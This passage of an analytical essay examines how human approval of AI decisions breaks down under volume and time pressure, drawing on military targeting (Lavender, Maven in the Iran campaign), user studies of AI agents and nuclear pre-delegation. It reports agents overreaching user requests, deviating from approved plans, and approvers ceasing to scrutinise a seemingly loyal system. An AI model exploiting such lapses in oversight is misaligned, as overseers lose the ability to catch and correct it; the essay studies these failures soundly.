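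The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct and then allowed staff to rely on the lists. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking a target's sex could catch a woman wrongly marked as a fighter, but it could not catch the same mistake about a man.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. This conflicts with the officers' account of what the software did. The two accounts of the reviews could both be accurate, since the military described its rules and the officers described their practice. The 20-second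 figure comes from anonymous officers, not from published records.

If their account is right, a shortage of attention explains only part of it. One person working ten-hour days would need about 123 days to review 37,000 names for two minutes each, and about 21 days at 20 seconds each. An army, unlike a sole approver, can assign more people and keep the two-minute review.

The evidence is weaker in the case of a school strike in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran, in which US forces used the Maven targeting software. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children. Neither the strike nor the speed of the campaign is seriously disputed.

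The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a hurried approver missed a warning or whether the old intelligence would have misled a careful one too.

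Even an approver with time to spare may defer to the machine. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) calls this *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn argues that putting a human in front of a military AI system can create a false sense of security. But sometimes the human should defer. In Kahn's example, pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer handles the launch better and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Deferring does harm when the machine is wrong and a careful human would have noticed.

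### A fixed number of real decisions

In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload shifts real authority because it reduces the share of requests that the superior has time to understand.

Suppose a ruler needs ten minutes to understand a request well enough to make an independent choice. In a ten-hour day that allows sixty real decisions, however many requests arrive. Suppose also that an AI system understands nine in ten of the requests the ruler doesn't, and that nothing happens when neither understands. Ignoring the few seconds it takes to sign, the day's decisions divide like this:

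| Requests a day | Ruler really chooses | AI system really chooses | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 240 | 60 | 162 | 18 |
| 600 | 60 | 486 | 54 |

At 600 requests a day, the ruler signs 546 orders, nine times as many as at 60. The ruler could have refused any of them, so formal authority is intact. But the ruler makes only as many real choices as before, and the system now makes eight times that number.

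Sixty real decisions a day is still a lot for a head of state. If they are the sixty that matter most, the ruler may have lost little that he or she cared about. But it is hard to find those sixty among 600 requests without reading all 600. If the AI system picks them, it also influences which matters the ruler thinks about.

The model also shows why a trusted system gets less scrutiny. As before, *B* is the ruler's gain from his or her own favourite option, α the fraction of it that the system's favourite brings, and *e* the system's chance of understanding the request. Without reading, the ruler expects α × *e* × *B*. Understanding the request raises this to *B*, so the gain from understanding it is

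(1 − α × *e*) × *B*.

If the system understands nine requests in ten and wants exactly what the ruler wants (α = 1), the gain from reading is only 0.1*B*. If the system's favourites are worth half as much to the ruler (α = 0.5), the gain is 0.55*B*. So a ruler has the least reason to read the requests of a capable system that seems loyal. But reading is also one of the main ways to find out whether the system is still loyal, so if α fell from 1 to 0.5, a ruler who had stopped reading might keep signing for a long time before noticing.

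Users of AI describe the same habit. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recalled checking an AI system's work at first, then letting it get on with the job once it seemed to be doing well.

When a boss is overloaded, human subordinates put in more effort, which partly makes up for the boss's lost control. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates work harder to learn about projects when they expect the boss to overrule them less often. A ruler would probably gain less extra effort from AI systems, which can work just as hard whether or not anyone reads their proposals.

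### Can better requests restore scrutiny?

Perhaps people rubber-stamp because the requests are badly designed. If so, a ruler could keep real authority by asking for clearer information or by making fewer, larger decisions. Researchers tested several versions of this idea in 2026.

Many requests are uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and finds that the way users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Similarly, a ruler who approves "phase two of the border plan" without seeing phase two permits whatever it contains.

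Clearer displays seem to make people faster without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people supervising an agent that browses the web. In their first study, participants used an existing display that listed the agent's steps. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

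The researchers then built a new display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people tested it and found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. When the participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. Faster reviews at the same accuracy would still help a ruler with a long queue, provided the extra confidence didn't lead the ruler to check less.

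Alarms help when something has already detected the problem. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect the check missed. People readily spotted the faulty code when the check failed. When it didn't, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Similarly, a ruler would probably stop at a request marked "leaves the capital undefended", but might approve the same move if the summary left out that warning.

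*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which sending people fewer requests did not restore scrutiny. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the seven. For a second group, software approved eight harmless actions automatically, leaving people to decide on the other ten. The seven now made up most of the requests, yet people approved 46% of them.

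A third group set rules in advance and received about eleven requests each. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent back to them, but this comparison is weaker because Yan recruited part of the group separately and its members didn't all see the same requests. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether a shorter queue prevents fatigue. Some people may also have approved an extra, such as $12 travel insurance, because they liked it. Still, the results count against the idea that people start reading critically as soon as they have less to read.

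Asking people to make larger decisions looks more promising. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions, so people evidently think about plans. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often they would catch a dangerous one.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. If a ruler approves a plan for 4,200 actions and trusts it in the same way, nobody checks whether the actions match the plan.

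Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI also erodes the skills people need to oversee it. They recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments, training in how to recognise fatigue, and schedules that rotate reviewers before their attention fails. Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to take such measures because they can train and test the people who use their systems. A ruler could adopt the first two measures, which would lengthen the queue, but rotation would require a second approver.

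## When does waiting for approval cost more than acting without it?

Careful approval takes time, and whether that time is well spent depends on what happens during the wait. Suppose an AI system's proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, the approver catches a wrong action with probability *q*, and a wrong action that goes ahead does harm *H*. If waiting for the approver costs *D* on average, waiting is worthwhile when

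*p* × *q* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose one proposed air strike in ten is a mistake, each mistake does 100 units of harm, and waiting for approval causes 3 units of harm per request on average because some targets get away. An approver who catches half the mistakes prevents an average of 5 units of harm per request, so waiting is better. An approver who catches 14% of them, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the planted command, prevents only 1.4 units, so letting the machine act without approval is better. The comparison leaves out any value the ruler places on making the final decision, and a ruler who fears losing control may accept delays that a general would not.

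Much of the military debate about AI and speed is about how large these quantities are.

### The slowest step in the loop

Military writers usually discuss tempo in terms of US Air Force colonel John Boyd's *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act). A fighter pilot sees an aircraft, works out whose it is and where it is heading, chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out and then looks again. A pilot who completes the loop faster than the opponent changes the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change.

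A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, applies the observe-orient-decide-act loop to AI. In its account, software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but it can't speed up human thought, so a human at the "decide" step limits the speed of the whole loop.

How much the human slows the loop depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an air force needs 20 minutes to observe, 30 to orient, 2 to decide and 8 to act. If AI makes the first two steps almost instant, the loop shrinks from an hour to 10 minutes. Removing the human would then shorten it only to 8 minutes, the time the aircraft takes to reach the target. In a computer network, where the action may take one second, removing the same two-minute decision would make the loop more than a hundred times as fast.

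Two minutes is also the best case. If every decision goes to one approver who is busy 90% of the time, the average request waits 18 minutes before its two-minute review. The air force's loop then takes 28 minutes, and approval accounts for 20 of them.

Boyd considered orientation the most important step in the OODA loop. A force that decides quickly but misunderstands the battle may only make its mistakes sooner.

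### The case for removing the human

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue against the official American view that people working with AI will outperform either alone. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they compare the commander to a television comedy character who wraps chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she can't wrap them all, so she hides the rest in her hat and blouse. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates go by and orders the belt to run faster.

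Hill and Gerras expect something similar in a high-intensity war. Masses of sensors and drones will require decisions faster than people can make them, and because nobody can slow the pace of the fighting, a backlog will form. The longer decisions are delayed, the more out of date the AI's recommendations will be. Officers will then improvise, and may bundle many small decisions into one approval, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change the system's settings without permission so that it shows them less information or decides more cases alone. The human will appear to be in control while the machine makes most of the choices, and these workarounds may cause failures that nobody planned for.

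They conclude that weapons that can kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They also suggest that an AI designed to weigh the risks to people might choose more humanely than a person using an AI built only to give advice.

The Cipher Brief makes a narrower argument. It says people should keep making most defence decisions, including those in planning, logistics and personnel, but that human approval becomes a problem in contests where an opponent lets machines run the whole decision loop. Its main example is cyber defence. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. An organisation that has a person review each repair may therefore be attacked before the repair is approved.

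According to the article, a reviewer who repeats the AI's work also gives up most of the speed, while one who doesn't may add little safety. If the review becomes a formality, *q* in the comparison above is close to zero but *D* is not, so the organisation accepts the delay and gets almost no protection.

The evidence on hurried approvers supports Hill and Gerras's claim that people under pressure defer to machines. But they reason about how officers would behave and don't report a trial in which a force did better without human approval. They also assume that nobody can delay the decision. That may be true for an army under attack, but it is much less true for a ruler whose machines recommend dismissing a tax official.

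### The case for keeping the human

A mistake made at machine speed can spread before anyone can stop it. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, compares this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. An exchange can suspend trading, but no equivalent authority stands above two hostile armies, so a "flash war" between their machines might continue until one government found a way to stop it.

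Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, adds in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that fear of losing quickly can be destabilising, because a government that expects to lose within hours has more reason to strike first. In a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the research organisation RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game with imagined machines, so it shows how such a crisis could develop but not how likely one is.

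Speed can also take choices away from a commander before the commander knows they exist. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, distinguishes this from automation bias. A biased commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the others, and the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains.

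Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, saw a small example in a training exercise. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with a lowered head. It ranked that camera below footage that seemed to match better. An analyst who rewound the recording recognised the role-player's uneven walk. Nothing had malfunctioned, and a reviewer who looked only at the top-ranked footage would have had no reason to object. Similarly, a ruler could carefully read all 240 of the day's requests and still miss a better option that was never among them.

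Talbert accepts full machine speed for missile defence and would slow down only the decisions that people can't reverse. For those, the officer who finds a target should not also authorise the attack. The system should hide its confidence score until a reviewer has recorded a first opinion, and the person who authorises a strike should have to explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. These measures take time and staff, and Talbert expects people under pressure to bypass them.

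Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as an easy way to get predictions, such as where a convoy will be in an hour. A decision also needs judgment about which outcomes are worth having. As predictions become easier to get, commanders have more opportunities to act and need more judgment to choose among them. Automation works best where the data are good and people have already agreed on what they want.

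In British targeting practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, as Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help a peace settlement will need. A head of state probably knows more about these risks than about how to identify a vehicle in a satellite image, so the ruler's limited time would be better spent on the policy question. However, Summers believes that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and will have to redesign it.

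### A five-second minimum

One proposed compromise is a mandatory pause. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

The five-second figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even a minimal understanding of their surroundings. Their understanding improved with more time up to about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less. In separate research on telling friendly forces from enemies, position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse. Five seconds falls between these limits.

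This evidence is indirect, because a driver has to understand a road that is in plain view, while an officer may have to check whether a radio signal came from the boat in the picture. In five seconds, the officer might notice an obvious error but would hardly have time to investigate it.

ARI acknowledges that the pause would be a disadvantage against a rival whose weapons didn't have one. Again, the disadvantage is larger when the loop is shorter. A five-second pause would add less than 1% to a ten-minute air strike, but it would make a one-second exchange between drones six times as long. The proposal therefore lets commanders waive the minimum pause and exempts systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles.

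A five-second minimum delay also does not guarantee that the approver spends five seconds on each request. If twenty recommendations reach one approver together, all twenty pauses end five seconds later, and the approver has had an average of a quarter of a second for each. To prevent this, the system would have to start each pause only when the approver opened the request. One person could then clear at most 720 requests an hour, fewer than the thousand decisions an hour that US Army leaders want from a unit.

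### The pace of the Iran campaign

AI helped speed up Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US air campaign against Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

AI mainly shortened the work before the decision. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Maven software replaced eight or nine separate systems with one display. The software suggested which unit was best placed to hit a target, by what route and with which weapon. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. In March, DefenseScoop quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, as saying that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions. According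 to The Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that threat intelligence now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes.

Faster preparation puts pressure on the people responsible for the next step. *AI at war in Iran* (2026), published by the British think tank RUSI, quotes its AI specialist Noah Sylvia as saying during the campaign that commanders were under more pressure to create targets quickly.

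But human approval doesn't seem to have set the pace for most of the war. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, US forces spent the first day working through Central Command's long-standing target list. After the tenth day they settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original list was also probably running out, and new targets took time to identify and check.

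A single approver could almost have kept up with that later pace. Reviewing 300 targets at two minutes each would take ten hours, and reviewing 500 would take nearly seventeen. At the Maven officer's 45 seconds per target, 500 would take just over six hours. These figures count only the targets that US forces struck, and an approver would also have to review the ones he or she rejected. The first day's targets were too many to review in a day, but a ruler could have spent four days before the war working through a long-standing list.

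Some targets could not wait like this. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports the Pentagon's count of 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which forces engaged in real time. That is about 105 a day, which would take three and a half hours to review at two minutes each. A ruler would have had time to review them all while on duty, but if they came up evenly round the clock, about 61 a day would have arrived during the ruler's fourteen hours off duty. The ruler's absence would have been a bigger problem than the number of targets.

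People disagree about what the campaign achieved. In remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 8 April that the military had met every objective. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) concludes that US forces degraded Iran's core military capabilities but did not fully achieve some of their stated aims. CSIS found that Iran's missile and drone launches fell sharply after the first four days, but Iran kept damaging energy facilities in the Gulf. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* describes an impressive air campaign during which the Strait of Hormuz remained closed.

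Nobody can rerun the war at a slower pace, so it is hard to tell how much of the military success came from AI and how much from American control of the air. It is clearer that striking targets faster did not by itself reopen the strait or make Iran stop firing.

### Deciding before the battle

An attacker who chooses when to start can make the important decisions in advance, when there is time for human judgment. Burak Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked* (RUSI, 2026) compares Epic Fury with Operation Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In Midnight Hammer, seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen bombs on two sites in about 25 minutes. Planners had spent years testing the bombs and matching them to the targets, so the pilots did not have to choose either.

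Oktenli thinks that Epic Fury left no time for this kind of checking, and he blames that for the strike on the school in Minab, though the cause is still disputed. He also worries about allied forces. NATO members can use a "red card" to refuse a strike that breaks their national rules, but only if a commander has time to look at the target.

The comparison is uneven, as Oktenli partly accepts. A few fixed sites that intelligence agencies have watched for years are easier to plan for than thousands of targets, many of which move. He recommends, more narrowly, that every operation have an identifiable point at which a person exercised authority and someone confirmed that the data were current. For a ruler, that point could come days before the attack. The ruler would keep more authority by approving a detailed plan on Monday than by approving individual strikes at 45 seconds each on Thursday,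 provided the forces follow the plan and the facts have not changed in between.

### How long can each decision wait?

A ruler who is the only approver becomes a bottleneck when an answer takes longer to arrive than the situation allows, or when requests take more time than the ruler has. If neither applies, the ruler can approve every case.

The available time ranges from milliseconds to months. ARI gives the figures for the weapons in this table, and The Cipher Brief gives the figure for software flaws. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes the standard 72-hour US cycle for planning a day's air missions. The times for moving targets and civilian matters are rough illustrations.

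| Decision | Time available | Could one ruler approve each case? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an anti-tank missile | Milliseconds | No |
| Stopping a rocket, or an aircraft attacking a ship | Seconds | No |
| Repairing a newly disclosed software flaw | Less than a day on average, and falling | Often, if there are few |
| Striking a moving target | Minutes | Sometimes, while on duty |
| Stopping an armed attacker in a city | Minutes | Rarely |
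| Planned air strike | Up to 72 hours | Yes, up to several hundred a day |
| Planned arrest | Days | Yes, if there are few |
| Senior appointment | Weeks | Yes |
| Annual budget | Months | Yes, in broad terms |

If the Zero Day Clock's projections are right, the average time to attack will fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028, which would move software flaws up the table.

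Averages also hide many late answers. Take a ruler who is always on duty, takes two minutes per review on average and is busy 80% of the time. The average latency is ten minutes. With random arrivals and exponentially varying review times, the chance that an answer takes longer than *t* minutes is

*e*^(−*t*/10).

When the average answer takes ten minutes, the ruler misses 37% of opportunities that last ten minutes, 61% of those that last five, and 5% of those that last half an hour. Putting urgent requests first would lower these percentages, but no ordering helps when the review itself takes longer than the opportunity lasts.

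Even when each decision can wait, one person may have too many to review. Suppose a country's police want to make 5,000 planned arrests a day, and each could wait until the evening. At two minutes each, reviewing one day's arrests would take 167 hours, so a ruler who worked ten hours a day would add almost 157 hours of work to the backlog daily. After a week or two, even arrests that could wait for days would be late. By contrast, reviewing a budget with 10,000 lines at the same pace would take 333 hours, which a ruler with three months to prepare it could manage in about three and a half hours a day.

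### Could the ruler slow the machines down?

A ruler with no fast rival could order the machines to wait for approval. If AI systems run a tax office, for example, the ruler can limit them to 240 requests a day and leave the rest of their capacity unused, because nobody outside the government sets a deadline. The Cipher Brief similarly recommends slowing a system or narrowing its scope until reviewers can do their job properly.

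This ruler loses output, because most of the actions the systems could carry out never happen. Some of them might have been useless, and a ruler who cares more about control than prosperity may accept the loss. The loss would be easier to see if a neighbouring country let its machines work and grew richer, since wealth can pay for an army. A civilian government that could manage with slow approvals for ten years might then face a stronger rival.

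Delay can do harm even when no foreign rival is involved. A fire, a bank run or an epidemic gets worse while the ruler is reading, and conspirators at home can choose to act while the ruler is asleep. The ruler would therefore need at least two procedures, one for matters that can wait and a faster one for emergencies. Someone or something other than the ruler must then recognise an emergency and switch to the faster procedure.

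Rivals could also agree to slow down together. If neither side's weapons attacked without a human decision, neither would fall behind by waiting for one. But a system that waits for a person today could stop waiting after a software update, and an opponent might not find out until a war began. Such an agreement would therefore be harder to verify than a limit on the number of missiles.

### What governments require

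US policy requires human judgment but does not require a human to approve every attack. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. ARI points out that the directive doesn't define judgment, so an operator who glances at a recommendation could satisfy it, and so could a system that attacks without human approval. When the revision came out, Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

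The Trump administration has since pushed for faster deployment. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. One of its aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and news coverage since then does not appear to describe a new version.

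The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more detail into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises the defence bill that the committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would require that human operators can supervise autonomous systems, intervene and take manual control, and that the systems record how they selected targets. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. The supervision rules allow management by exception as well as approval by consent, so they would not guarantee that a person approves each strike. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such protections in the final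 law.

Suppliers can also impose limits, at least for a while. In January, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action. By May, Klare reports, the government had barred Anthropic from serving the military and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

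The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use such weapons on a larger scale. Under a memo of 30 November, a new command for drones and other autonomous systems should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan reorganises the forces but doesn't change the rule on human judgment.

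The United States and China have endorsed human control in general terms. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

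Bessent's version would take very little of a ruler's time. It calls for a human in every military decision that AI makes, but it doesn't specify which human or how closely that person must review the decision. A president who approved the start of a campaign and let junior officers approve 13,000 targets with little review could claim to have complied.

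## What have leaders done about nuclear and cyber decisions that could not wait for them?

Nuclear command is the closest precedent for a ruler whose approval may come too late. Wellerstein observes in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019) that in almost every nuclear-armed state, one person appears to hold the authority to order a launch. A missile attack could leave that person only minutes to decide, or kill them before they do.

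*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress requested, describes decision windows that range from a few days to a few minutes. Within that time, officials have to work out what has happened, prepare options for the president and send the president's order to the forces. A shorter window makes a miscalculation more likely.

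Staying available to decide can also put the leader in danger. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 comparison of nuclear and cyber command, Feaver and Geers quote a 1978 Pentagon advisory panel on what would happen if an attack caught the president in Washington. The panel said the president could command the forces until the missiles arrived or try to escape, but not both.

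### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict the *always/never dilemma*. Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, and they should never launch otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. Requiring a code from the capital stops a rogue officer from using a warhead, but it also stops a loyal officer once an attack has destroyed the capital. Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that civilian leaders control these weapons more tightly than ordinary ones.

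Feaver also distinguishes two ways of running a nuclear force. Under *assertive control*, which favours "never", political leaders make sure that nobody can use the weapons without them, for example by fitting coded locks or storing warheads apart from missiles. Under *delegative control*, which favours "always", officers hold weapons that are ready to fire and have some discretion over when to fire them. According to Lewis and Tertrais's *Pressing the Button* (2019), states have moved back and forth between the two depending on how urgently they thought they might have to respond and how well their politicians and generals got on.

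Lewis and Tertrais also separate the legal authority to use a nuclear weapon from the physical ability to use it. A leader normally keeps the authority and spreads the ability among many people, so that no one of them can fire alone. Pre-delegation, or permission given in advance, has to hand over both. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who may act when no orders come from the capital must already hold everything needed to give a valid launch order. The crews who receive that order can't tell whether the leader's written conditions for it have been met, so the commander is able to launch even when those conditions forbid it.

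### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the mid-1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. In May 1957 he issued a broader authorisation, which applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a specific decision by the president or whoever was acting in the president's place.

The detailed instructions that followed remained secret for four decades. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists among the recipients the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands. Feaver and Geers put the number of commanders who held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations at up to seven, all three- or four-star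 officers. They could use nuclear weapons without a presidential decision if Soviet or Chinese forces:

- launched missiles at the United States from a submarine;
- made a nuclear attack on the United States;
- attacked a major US force with missiles or aircraft; or
- made a major assault on an area abroad that major US forces occupied.

The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

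Most of these conditions did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons first. Burr notes that if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Eisenhower had reservations, but NATO's plans at the time also called for using nuclear weapons early in any major war in central Europe.

Eisenhower worked hard to keep the permission narrow. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He had officials tighten the wording so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he asked the Pentagon to brief the commanders so that they all understood the instructions the same way. Only six or seven of them were to read the text, and each would have to certify that he had shown it to nobody else. Secretary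 of State John Foster Dulles still expected it to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

These precautions depended on the commanders interpreting the conditions as Eisenhower did. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Every scenario in Burr's account begins with an enemy attack, so LeMay would have gone beyond those scenarios by striking first. Burr judges that Eisenhower had great confidence in his commanders, and a ruler without such confidence could hardly have signed the same document.

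Instructions written years ahead can also be wrong for the crisis that occurs. By 1968 a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack had killed the president or nobody could find him. A Soviet attack could therefore have led to the destruction of China. That October, as Feaver and Geers recount, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended that commanders be able to limit the response to one of the two countries, and that they answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

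According to Feaver and Geers, presidents did not rely on the legal line of succession, which starts with the vice president, because an attack might kill many of these people at once and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Passing command automatically down a line of military officers would be faster, but several people might each believe they were in charge as communications failed and came back. Pre-delegation cost almost nothing and kept the legal authority with the president, who could take command again once back in touch, although this would be harder in practice because a commander might already have begun a strike.

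The United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these permissions in 1976. Whether any exist today is not public.

British prime ministers have used a smaller version of the same arrangement. Each writes a letter by hand to the commander of a nuclear-armed submarine, with instructions for a nuclear war. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the crew destroys it unread if the commander never needs it. The prime minister decides in advance what to do, and the commander only has to judge whether it is time to open the letter.

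### Perimeter

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear launch process. Its Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, could send launch orders to missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. In a test on 13 November 1984, the Soviets fired two long-range missiles forty minutes apart. American intelligence watched the test but at first saw nothing unusual, according to Blair (1993).

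Someone first had to switch Perimeter on, as Lewis and Tertrais note. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as earth tremors, flashes of light and sudden changes in air pressure. Three duty officers waited in a deep bunker. If the system went ahead, it would fire command missiles that, while in flight, would radio launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles. Those missiles would then launch even if their own crews were dead, as Beudot describes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

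Writers disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Blair called it a "doomsday machine" and wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead. Lewis and Tertrais insist that a person stays in the decision-making loop, and that people confuse Perimeter with "Dead Hand", a Soviet concept that nobody built. Much of this disagreement may come from writers having different steps in mind. Perimeter did not need a living leader or living crews at every silo, but it kept three officers in between as deputies with a narrow job, and machinery handled the other steps.

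Perimeter may also have given Soviet leaders more time to decide. Without it, a leader who expected a first strike to destroy the chain of command would have to decide before the missiles landed, based on a radar warning that might be false. Being sure of retaliation would let the leader wait to see whether anything exploded. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Russian specialists gave this as the system's purpose. One of them, Zheleznyakov, said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". These are the recollections of insiders who had reason to present the system favorably, but whatever its builders intended, an automatic rule for what happens if a ruler is killed can reduce the pressure on that ruler to act hastily while alive.

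Sturdier forces also reduce the need for delegation, without automating anything, because they let the decision itself wait. Chambers and colleagues recommend making American weapons and communications more likely to survive an attack, and improving warning and advisers' training, so that a president would feel less need to decide at once. Wellerstein reports that Blair would have gone further and given up the land-based missiles that a country must fire quickly or risk losing. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option of a fast launch because they think it helps deter attacks.

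### North Korea's automatic strike

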